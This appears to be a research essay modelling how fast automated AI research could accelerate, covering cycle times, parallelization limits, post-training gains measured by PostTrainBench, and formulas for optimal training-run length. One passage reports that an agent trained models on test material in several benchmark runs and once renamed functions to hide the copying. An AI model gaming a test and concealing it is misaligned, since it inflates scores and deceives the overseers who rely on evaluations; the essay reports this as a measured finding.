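At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. When the cycle time reaches its minimum, the growth rate stops climbing and capability grows exponentially at a machine pace. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the chips, the training data or the approach to building AI, and it could be well below the best intelligence that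 is physically possible.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability and takes a year when people do the research. If automation eventually cuts the cycle to one month and can't cut it further, progress stops accelerating, but capability still doubles twelve times a year, which is a 4,096-fold annual gain.

A minimum cycle time caps the growth rate only if the gain per cycle is also limited. Burtsev's ceiling of ln(R)/τ depends on the same condition, since it treats R, the strength of the loop, as fixed. If better AI makes each successive model a bigger improvement than the last, growth can keep accelerating even if the cycle length stays the same.

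### How fast progress could be with three-month cycles

Suppose each cycle takes three months and squares the AI's capability, starting from 2. Capability is 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine, and 65,536 after a year. After two years it is a 78-digit number. This growth is consistent with Ord's theorem, because capability is still finite on every date.

Squaring the number doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is 65,536 times as intelligent in any ordinary sense. Ord points out that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and that the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. If capability here were measured by its logarithm, it would only double each cycle. Using the logarithm doesn't change whether growth is singular, because if either measure becomes infinite, the other does too.

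The growth in the example is much harder to achieve if capability means effective training compute and the developer has a fixed number of chips. Every three-month run then uses the same number of FLOP, so all the growth has to come from training efficiency. Going from 2 to 65,536 in one year takes 15 doublings of efficiency: one in the first cycle, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth.

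Efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months. At that rate, capability grows about 1.6 times in each three-month cycle, going from 2 to about 13 in a year. To reach 65,536 in that year, research would have to run at 1.5 times the recent pace in the first cycle, then at 3, 6 and 12 times, with no additional chips for experiments.

The standard growth model allows this. With cycles of fixed length, each cycle in the equation from Chan and colleagues eventually raises capability to the power r, apart from a constant factor, where r is λ/β. Squaring corresponds to an r of 2, which is higher than all three central estimates that they take from Ho and Whitfill (between 1.2 and 1.9). Their averaged values give an r of about 1.4, which is why the stepped results for the first year were so modest. All these figures leave out the limits that a fixed supply of chips puts on experiments.

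Ord accepts that a minimum cycle time doesn't make progress slow or safe. He notes that AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the progress curve. If progress were ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers, a decade's worth would take one year.

His disagreement with Davidson is therefore smaller than it first seems. Neither expects capability to become infinite, and Davidson's rule works until runs reach their minimum length. If runs now take three months and the minimum is one day, developers could shorten them to match a roughly ninetyfold increase in the pace of research. If the minimum is one month, they could match only a threefold increase.

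### Long cycles and larger jumps

If research ran at ten times the recent pace while cycles still took three months, efficiency would improve about a hundredfold per cycle, and a single model could deliver all of that gain. If developers also cut the cycle to nine days, the jump from one model to the next would still be about 1.6-fold.

A slow cycle might therefore be worse for safety in one respect. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power. In the squaring example, a company goes from 256 to 65,536 in one step, with no model in between that anyone could test or live with. Long cycles do give people more time to study the current model, but much of what they learn might not apply to the next one.

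Chan and colleagues allow that waiting for training could slow overall progress while each model still improves on its predecessor by a wider margin. Developers could make these jumps smaller by training smaller models along the way or releasing unfinished versions, but each extra training run would take chips from the main one.

### Limits on dividing research among many workers

Parts of the cycle other than a long training run might also be hard to shorten. In 1999 Hal Finney objected to Moravec's model, arguing that returns would diminish and that coordinating a growing number of computers and people would waste effort. Hanson (1999) quotes his message in *Re: Hans Moravec*. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats coordination as a variable missing from the growth models.

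Those models already allow for researchers getting in one another's way. But they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, a million times as many researchers would make progress 250 million times as fast, and software that now takes 4.5 months to double would double in about a twentieth of a second. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

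Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over, and adding people wouldn't remove the wait between rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line might remove it, because the engineers could then test many changes at once.

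He calls anything that helps people or AIs work side by side "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. He sees two reasons for this limit in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

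The outcome depends on how fast the technology for working in parallel improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the software itself improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely. That last case looks much like the machine-paced phase Ord describes, though for a different reason.

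Trammell's argument implies that even instant training might not make the cycle very short. Davidson's calculation divides a cycle into research and training, and assumes that better AI can keep shortening the research part. Trammell argues that the tools available at any moment limit how much AI can shorten it, though better tools can raise that limit. Faster chips could also shorten each experiment, but in a software feedback loop the chips don't improve.

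AI researchers may work together better than people do, because new copies start with everything the earlier ones knew and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time gain. AI can also speed up research by getting smarter, without adding workers. At present, though, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a very large team of them may produce fewer different ideas than its size suggests.

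Nobody knows where the limit lies. Trammell says researchers have barely studied it, and thinks a lack of researchers has usually mattered more in the past. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. The experiment would be fairly cheap, but because a small model trains quickly, we might learn little from it about research that depends on long experiments.

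### What companies would need to report

The evidence on training time is also thin. Chan and colleagues judge that training runs are the most important of the slow steps that could hold back AI research. They mention two ways around the problem, which are improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining and reducing the amount of training a model needs, but they consider it unclear how far either can go. The evidence they discuss on diminishing returns doesn't help much, because estimates of λ and β measure how research effort turns into better methods, not how long a company takes to put those methods into a working model.

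Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider broader, standard reports to governments and outside auditors, which could cover the extent to which training runs, experiments, computing power and hard-to-automate tasks each limit progress.

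Release dates are a poor substitute, since a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A useful report would give the time from the start of one cycle until the next model is doing research, and how much better that model is. Without the second number, regulators couldn't tell a slow company from one whose models were improving in larger jumps.

Even perfect reports couldn't show whether growth was heading for a singularity, because Ord's conditions depend on every future cycle. Suppose a company reports three cycles of 90, 60 and 45 days. Those numbers fit a pattern in which the time above a 30-day minimum halves with every cycle. They also fit a pattern in which the nth cycle takes 180/(n+1) days. This second pattern has no minimum, but its times fall too slowly for a singularity. The next cycle would take 37.5 days under the first pattern and 36 under the second,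 and one bad week of hardware failures could hide that difference.

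## The view that much of the loop can avoid pretraining

Companies also improve their models between pretraining runs by rewriting their instructions, connecting them to new tools, making them cheaper to run and training them further on chosen tasks. If these changes make AI researchers much better, companies can make most improvements without waiting three months, and both Davidson's extra doubling and Ord's minimum cycle time matter less.

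A commenter on *The great data integration schlep*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case against an earlier report by Davidson. The commenter argues that improvements built on already-trained models could compound without extra chips or retraining from scratch, but doesn't estimate how far this could go.

### What improvements after pretraining are worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first systematic estimate of such improvements. Improvements in maths and coding scores have no common unit, so the researchers measured each one by the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score after a developer applies a new technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to match it. The technique's compute-equivalent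 gain is C′/C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's pretraining.

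| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
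| Training a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved itself | more than 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

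Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. But the estimates come from other researchers' published results, and each applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. For example, a calculator can make a model much better at arithmetic without making it much better at designing experiments.

Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. In AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, adding six techniques one after another raised a small model's success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, with 1,000 candidate solutions per problem. Three of the six steps lowered the score. Together, the six techniques were worth about a sixfold increase in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues left open how much all such techniques could add in combination, and how the gains change as models get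 larger.

Later experiments give better evidence on what scaffolding is worth with current models, and on whether AI agents can do post-training themselves.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

The quickest changes leave the model's parameters unchanged. A developer, or the AI itself, can rewrite the prompt, add a tool or change the program that controls what the model does next.

Some of the best evidence comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to measure how well AI agents can post-train other models. It gives an agent ten hours, internet access and one high-end chip to post-train a small model to do well on one benchmark, with no starter code, training data or suggested method. There are 28 combinations of four small models and seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, coding, tool use, health advice and creative writing. The agent's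 own parameters stay fixed, so running the same agent in different scaffolding shows how much the scaffolding affects its performance.

The software an agent runs in can greatly affect its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent software but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The small models it was training score 7.5% without that training, so in OpenCode the agent barely improved them. Claude Opus 4.5, however, did about equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's software.

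GLM-4.7, a model from Z.AI, also made no overall progress in OpenCode. *ANDES* (2026) gave it a tool for generating training data, and its score rose to 33.4%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) raised the score of a newer model, GLM-5.2, from 31.7% to 39.0%. Its scaffolding chooses strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. For comparison, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent software raised the score from 27.2% to 36.2%. On this one task, better scaffolding raised the score nearly as much as a new model release did.

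The largest gains probably come from removing obstacles, which a developer can do only once. GLM-4.7 struggled to complete the training process in its original scaffolding, and agents that can already complete it have less to gain. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that leading agents reliably carry out the strategy they choose, which leaves little room for improvement in execution. *TrainExplorer* suggests that their choice of strategy holds them back. Agents tend to keep adjusting their first idea, but GLM-5.2 switched strategy four times as often in the new scaffolding as in the old.

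Ord doubts that an agent could keep improving for long by redesigning its own scaffolding while its underlying model stays the same. This is his judgement and not a measured result, but the pattern in PostTrainBench fits it.

The need to test whether each change helped also slows the loop. An agent can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but testing the new version on PostTrainBench takes 28 runs of up to ten hours each. Even if all of them run at once, a round takes most of a working day. The results are also noisy enough that Rank and colleagues repeated the runs of leading agents three times.

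### Cheaper inference

A company that halves the compute needed to run a model can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. It can do this by writing faster low-level code, storing the model's numbers less precisely or reusing earlier calculations, often without new training. According to *No Second Run*, agents already work on some of that low-level code by repeatedly proposing, running and measuring changes, and each trial takes a few chip-hours at most.

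The extra copies speed up research less than proportionally. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 for research labour, which allows for the fixed supply of chips for experiments. With that exponent, a tenfold cut in running costs allows ten times as many copies but only doubles the speed of research.

A company could instead let each copy think for longer. Several techniques in the table multiply the compute needed to run a model by 10 to 200, so more efficient inference makes them practical. For example, a version of AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

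AlphaCode could use a million attempts because testing a program takes almost no computation. Testing a million ideas for training a language model would take a million experiments, and those need the same chips. The savings are also limited, because a model of a given size has to do some arithmetic for every word it produces.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a small job can take only hours. PostTrainBench measures how well current AI agents fine-tune models. The scores below are weighted averages over its seven benchmarks and four small models.

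| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent Rank and colleagues tested | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as tested in *TrainExplorer* | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with *TrainExplorer*'s scaffolding | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The early agents were less impressive than the jump from 7.5% suggests. An untrained model often gives a correct answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching the developers' scores would take something harder, such as reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The newer scores are above 30%, so the agents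 may now be doing some of that harder work.

The developers used thousands of chip-hours for post-training, while the agents had ten. But the developers were making general-purpose assistants, and each agent had to do well on only one benchmark. That helps explain how an agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page treats the average score as a measure of broad post-training skill. The average covers many tasks, but each run produces a model specialized for one of them, and a company that wants a better AI researcher needs one model that is good at many things.

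*RSI-Master* (2026) extends the evidence to a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved maths research problems, the model scored 4 after automated post-training, while the developer's version scored 0. So the method isn't limited to tiny models, although 35 billion parameters is still small. In a separate test on specialised tasks, automated post-training improved on the base model on all 13 benchmarks with results and beat the developer's version on seven.

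Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in Rank and colleagues' tests and also broke the rules most often. The automated judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs for training on test material, and in one case the agent renamed functions, which hid the copying. The benchmark gives flagged runs the untrained model's score. In a company's own loop, cheating like this could raise scores without making the AI a better researcher.

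More time didn't always help. Agents reached 10% to 12% after an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

Large fine-tuning jobs can take much longer, even when they use a small share of the compute that pretraining did. Google used the cleaned scientific papers in the earlier table to make Minerva, a maths and science version of its PaLM model. The fine-tuning used a tenth as much compute as PaLM's pretraining but took 29 days, compared with 50 for the pretraining, because Google used a sixth as many chips. With as many chips as the pretraining, it would have taken about five days if the work divided well among them.

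### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things that its training data doesn't show. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says new techniques like this one kept AI progress on pace in 2025, when a shortage of good internet text would otherwise have slowed it.

The wait depends on how much compute this stage takes. For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning used about 0.2% as much as pretraining. At that share, the stage would add three and a half hours to the 72-day run in the earlier example. If it took half as much compute as pretraining, it would add 36 days at the same utilization. Companies don't routinely publish the current share. It has probably grown a great deal, since Ord attributes much of the recent progress in AI to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The more this route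 contributes, the less it can count as a quick alternative to pretraining. (Its minimum length also depends on how long each attempt takes, however many chips a company has.)

Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench results provide little evidence about this route, because the agents hardly used it. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks.

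How much reinforcement learning can add also depends on the base model. If the model never solves a task, training has no successes to reinforce. *No Second Run* warns that pretraining that makes a model's answers too uniform can raise its scores but reduce what reinforcement learning can add later. Forethought finds that what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers only to a limited extent, so automating AI research might require separate training tasks for most parts of the job. Some parts, such as writing fast code, are easy to score, but choosing a research direction is hard to score because the results may take months.

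### How much developers get from one base

PostTrainBench shows how much developers can improve small base models through post-training. With a few examples in the prompt, the base models average 45% on school maths problems and 31.5% on a coding test. After their developers' post-training, they average 87% and 71.5%. The gain is smaller on graduate-level science questions, from 22.6% to 36.2%.

Outsiders mostly have to guess whether successive versions of the leading closed models share a pretrained base. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 17.1% as a PostTrainBench agent. Later versions scored 23.2% (4.6), 28.6% (4.7) and 32.9% (4.8), all in Anthropic's own agent software. Judging by the version numbers, some of these models might share a base, but that is only an inference. Releases less than three months apart wouldn't prove it either, because a company can overlap pretraining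 runs.

It can also be unclear whether an open model reuses an older base. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 both include a model with 35 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. The matching sizes could mean that the two models share a base, but a developer can also pretrain the same design again on better data. Without a statement from each developer, nobody can reliably count how many releases in 2025 and 2026 reused an older base, or say how much of the improvement between releases came from post-training.

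### When only a new base will do

Some improvements can't reach an existing model through these routes. A new architecture usually needs new parameters, and better pretraining data doesn't help a model that has finished pretraining unless the developer resumes the run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress might come from better data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. A company can use some of the better data in fine-tuning, but it can't get the benefit of a larger pretraining run that way. Forethought suggests that if holding training compute constant would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, it would also halve r. Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 would then fall to about 0.7, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

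*No Second Run* illustrates how much post-training's success can depend on the base model. After fine-tuning on just 6 billion tokens, about 0.05% as many as its main pretraining run used, the paper's model had the highest average on four tests of agent skills, ahead of rivals with full post-training. But the team had already put 134 billion tokens of agent data into a late stage of that pretraining run. When the team gave several base models identical fine-tuning, its own model kept its place in the ranking.

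An old base model could also become a handicap as research moves on. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and Forethought argues that a few AI-written papers won't be enough, because current models need many examples to learn something well. An AI researcher built on an old base model would have to learn each new method from its instructions or from fine-tuning. AIs could write the missing material themselves, or developers could make models better at learning from their instructions. Forethought expects the lack of material to slow progress for a while but not stop it.

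### A continuing loop or a one-time gain

Short cycles don't help for long if each one adds less than the last. Suppose the first round of scaffolding changes makes AI researchers twice as productive, and each later round adds half as many doublings as the one before. All the rounds together add two doublings, a fourfold gain, however short each round is. For the loop to keep going, later rounds have to add about as much as earlier ones.

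Prompts and scaffolding probably fail that test on a fixed model. The chips limit how efficient inference can get, and the need for experiments limits the benefit well before that. Reinforcement learning seems likely to keep producing gains for longer, because AI can keep making harder tasks, but nobody has shown that it could replace new base models indefinitely.

These routes can matter even if their gains eventually run out, because each new base model gives developers something new to improve. Quick gains could therefore fill each wait between pretraining runs. In the earlier example, where a new model arrived every three months and nothing improved in between, software got 18 times better in 18 months and 107 times better in two years. If half of each gain, counted in doublings, reaches the AI researchers at once and the other half waits for the next model, the same equation gives a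 41-fold gain after 18 months and about 1,300-fold after two years. With no waiting at all, it gives 1,900-fold after 18 months. The half-and-half case is optimistic because it assumes that the quick gains never run out between models.

The calculation changes the timing of gains but doesn't add any. Davidson and Houlden already count fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference-time techniques as software progress, so if an estimate is based on past software progress, adding a bonus for these techniques would count them twice.

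PostTrainBench can't show how long the quick gains would last, because its agents improve small models instead of themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) comes closer, because it collects records of agents doing post-training tasks in order to train the model that does those tasks. A stronger test would have the improved agent run the next round of its own post-training, always starting from the same base model, for ten or twenty rounds. If the gains shrank quickly from round to round, the company would need a new base model to keep improving its agent.

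## How long a training run should last when methods keep improving

Training a new base model for longer lets a company do more computation on the same chips, but it also commits the company to methods that become more outdated every week. If methods improve fast enough, a rival that starts later and trains for less time can finish on the same day with a better model.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to derive a formula for the longest run worth doing. At the rates of progress used in the paper, the limit is between 6.5 months and 3.6 years, depending on what improves while the developer waits. The limit is shorter when methods improve faster, so a software feedback loop would reduce it.

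### The formula

Suppose a developer has to finish a model by date T and starts training on date S, so the run lasts T − S. If methods improve at a steady rate g, each day of a run that starts on date S is worth e^(gS) times as much as a day of a run that started on date zero. The developer keeps the same methods until the run ends. The best start date is the one that maximizes

**(T − S) · e^(gS)**

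The derivative with respect to S is

**e^(gS) · [g(T − S) − 1]**

and it equals zero when

**T − S = 1/g**

If more than 1/g remains before the deadline, the derivative is positive and the developer gains by waiting. If less remains, waiting makes the result worse. The best run therefore lasts 1/g, whatever the deadline is.

Suppose a developer has 200 days left. Waiting one more day to start training shortens the run by 1/200, or 0.5%, but lets the rest of the run use methods that are one day better. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if methods improve by more than 0.5% a day.

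The rate g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which methods improve each year. If methods get three times better each year, g is about 1.10 and the best run lasts 0.91 years. For any g, the best run is 1.44 times as long as the time methods take to become twice as good. Methods get about 2.7 times better during such a run, so even a model trained for the best length of time is well behind the latest research when it comes out.

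Missing the best length doesn't reduce effective training compute very much. For the same deadline, a run half as long as the best one gets 82% as much, a run a third as long gets 65%, and a run twice as long gets 74%.

### Hardware, algorithms and budgets

Sevilla and colleagues first consider improvements in hardware. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.46 years, so its growth rate g is 0.281 per year and the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years.

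Better algorithms give the developer another reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues use the estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition, about 1.7x a year, which adds 0.541 to g. The best run then lasts 1.2 years, which is the source of their headline limit of 14 to 15 months.

Training budgets were growing even faster, at about 2.8x a year. If a developer has to buy every chip before the run starts, waiting also allows it to buy a bigger cluster, and the best run length falls to 9.1 months when hardware progress is included, or 6.5 months when algorithmic progress is included too. But a developer may be able to add chips partway through, in which case it doesn't need to delay the start to benefit from next year's larger budget.

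| What improves over time | Best run if the cluster stays the same | Best run if the developer can add chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | – |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | – |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

The 10.2-month result is a little surprising because rising budgets make no difference to the best run length when only hardware improves and the developer can add chips, but they shorten it when algorithms improve too. When budgets rise, most of the computing happens late in the run, when the cluster is largest. Starting later loses some work on a small cluster but gives all the later work a better training recipe.

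Some of the figures in circulation are wrong. Sevilla and colleagues originally gave 2.5 months for the case that is now 6.5 months, because they used too high a growth rate for budgets. They corrected the calculation in June 2023, but their introduction still gives a limit of "less than 3 months" and their conclusion gives 2.5. Their older claim that adding chips allows runs of at least 1.2 years is also out of date, because they added the 10.2-month case in May 2026.

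In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, 3x a year, and hardware progress of 1.35x, and got a best run length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch left out budget growth because it reasoned that developers can add chips during a run. The case that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 suggests this was a mistake. Their new equation gives about 6.6 months with Epoch's newer rates and budget growth kept at 2.8x.

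### How long real runs have been

In its update, Epoch also found that training times grew by about 1.4x a year across 38 language models released since 2020. Each model had a known or estimated training time and was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. If training times kept growing at that rate, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

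Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2x a year since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7x a year, the speed of each chip 1.4x and training time 1.5x, so longer runs account for about a third of the growth. With constant training time and all else equal, compute would have grown about 2.7x a year. Companies can make up the difference by buying more chips, but they can't do that in a software feedback loop.

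The very largest runs seem to have stopped getting longer some time ago. In Epoch AI's list of notable models, six have a recorded duration and used at least 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Published | Training FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
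| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and took five days less to train. Most of the increase in training time came earlier, between GPT-3 in 2020 (15 days) and GPT-4 (95 days). If training time grew again by 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in about April 2028 instead of May 2027.

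The list has only six models, and the newest, LG's EXAONE 4.0, is from July 2025. It trained for 133 days with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. Developers with small clusters may need more time. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days.

### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

In 2023, a student working with Epoch's researchers tested the model against past training runs. Only 95 of 746 runs were usable, mostly because the records for the rest didn't include a duration. The longest of the 95 took six months. This contradicted the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months by then because Epoch had raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. It was consistent with the other versions, which were all above nine months. But this is weak support for the reasoning behind them, because almost any limit above six months would also have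 fit the data.

The student also checked whether developers behaved as the model requires, and they mostly didn't. A developer who carefully timed a purchase would train on new chips. The average run used chips that had come out two and a half years earlier and gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar, even among the larger runs, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer. (This result is partly built in, since computation per dollar is the chip's speed per dollar multiplied by the length of the run.)

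Developers connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future chips or algorithms because they couldn't predict them well enough. New generations of chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get a developer the same chip.

The student was more than 95% confident that the model didn't describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, but still found its upper limits plausible. One of the model's authors later conceded much of this in a reply, writing that in practice developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The author still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

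Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that competition would enforce the limit even if nobody planned for it. Many companies start runs at different times, and the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will come from the company that happened to start closest to the best date.

Competition only loosely pushes companies toward the best run length. A run a third of that length gets about a third less effective compute, which a company can easily make up for with a bigger cluster. GPT-4 and Grok 3 trained for about the same time, but their compute differed 17-fold. Runs several times too long lose much more, so this is a better argument against very long runs than a prediction of how long typical runs last.

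Much of the criticism also concerns hardware. In a software feedback loop, developers can't buy more chips, so it doesn't matter how well they time their purchases. Better algorithms would still be hard to predict, and automated research might make them even harder to predict.

### Why runs are shorter than the limit

Frontier training runs last about three months, well below Epoch's figure of 8.6 months. Release pressure explains some of the difference. The formula leaves out the benefits of finishing early, but a company that releases a model five months sooner gets five more months of sales, and its researchers can also start using the model sooner.

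A short run also costs less than the formula implies. Sevilla and colleagues count the full price of the chips against a single run, but companies also use those chips to train their next model or serve customers. For the same deadline, a three-month run gets about two-thirds as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run and leaves the cluster free for the other five and a half months. Sevilla and colleagues recognize that the case for short runs is even stronger when developers rent a small part of a large supply of chips, and say these developers should wait as long as they can and then train briefly on many more chips.

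Long runs are also risky. When Meta trained OPT-175B, hardware failures kept training from running for more than a day or two at a stretch. A serious bug can also force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. Sevilla and colleagues add that it is better not to commit money to a long project when future progress is uncertain. They expect these factors to make the best run shorter than their estimates.

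Better methods sometimes reduce how much pretraining a developer needs. Epoch AI estimates that newer reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, and thinks this helped OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. A smaller training run can finish sooner on the same cluster, although the developer may choose to use fewer chips instead.

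Longer training runs make more sense if a developer can adopt better methods partway through, because starting early then means missing fewer improvements. If half of all progress, counted in doublings, can go into a run that has already started, the best run is 39% longer. If all of it could, the developer would have no reason to delay starting, and the formula would set no limit on the run's length.

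Epoch lists the training time of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, as 296 days. That is longer than the 8.6-month limit, but it doesn't contradict the formula, which covers runs whose methods stay fixed, because OpenAI kept changing the system's design and settings during training. Such changes can also leave the existing model worse than one trained from scratch, which is a drawback of reusing models.

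### Applying the formula to a software feedback loop

With a fixed number of chips, g depends only on how quickly training efficiency improves, not on hardware or budgets. The figures below come from a simple calculation that neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Davidson makes. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the best run lasts about 11 months. Epoch's interval for algorithmic progress, 2x to 6x a year, gives a range from 17 months down to 7. If efficiency doubled every month, the best run would last 44 days.

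Forethought describes its spreadsheet models using a pace of monthly doubling, and the models start with a 100-day training run. At that pace, a 100-day run is too long. A developer could wait 56 days, train for 44 with the newer methods, and finish on the same date with 1.6 times the effective training compute. The chips would also be free for research during the wait.

So a company in a fast loop would have good reason to shorten its runs, even if it cared only about how capable the next model was. This gives some support to Davidson's assumption that developers shorten their runs as research speeds up. The best length halves when g doubles, which is exactly the pattern his extra doubling requires. (The formula also works when progress accelerates, with g taken on the day the run starts, as long as N is above 1.)

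But early in an acceleration, developers would have little reason of this kind to shorten their runs. A 90-day run is far shorter than 11 months, and it would become too long only when training efficiency improved about 3.7 times as fast as 3x a year. If Davidson's rule cut a run from 100 days to 10 by the time progress was ten times as fast, the run would be much shorter than the 44 days that the formula recommends at that pace. On this measure alone, the 30-day first run in his spreadsheet looks like a better starting point than 10 days or 100.

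### One deadline and many models

In a feedback loop, the company uses each model for research until the next one is ready, so the quality of its models matters throughout the period, not just at a single deadline. Under the single-deadline formula, a company doing 11-month runs back to back would be using a model based on 22-month-old methods just before the next model arrived.

A simple change to the calculation takes this into account. Suppose a company trains continuously on the same cluster, and each run lasts L. A new model is based on methods that are already L old, and the company then uses it for another L, so on average its methods are 1.5L old. If the company wants the highest average number of doublings in effective training compute, it should maximize

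**ln(L) − 1.5gL**

which gives L = 2/(3g). The best run is two-thirds as long as under a single deadline:

| Growth in training efficiency | Best run for one deadline | Best run in a continuous series |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 10.9 months | 7.3 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 6.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Doubling every month | 44 days | 29 days |

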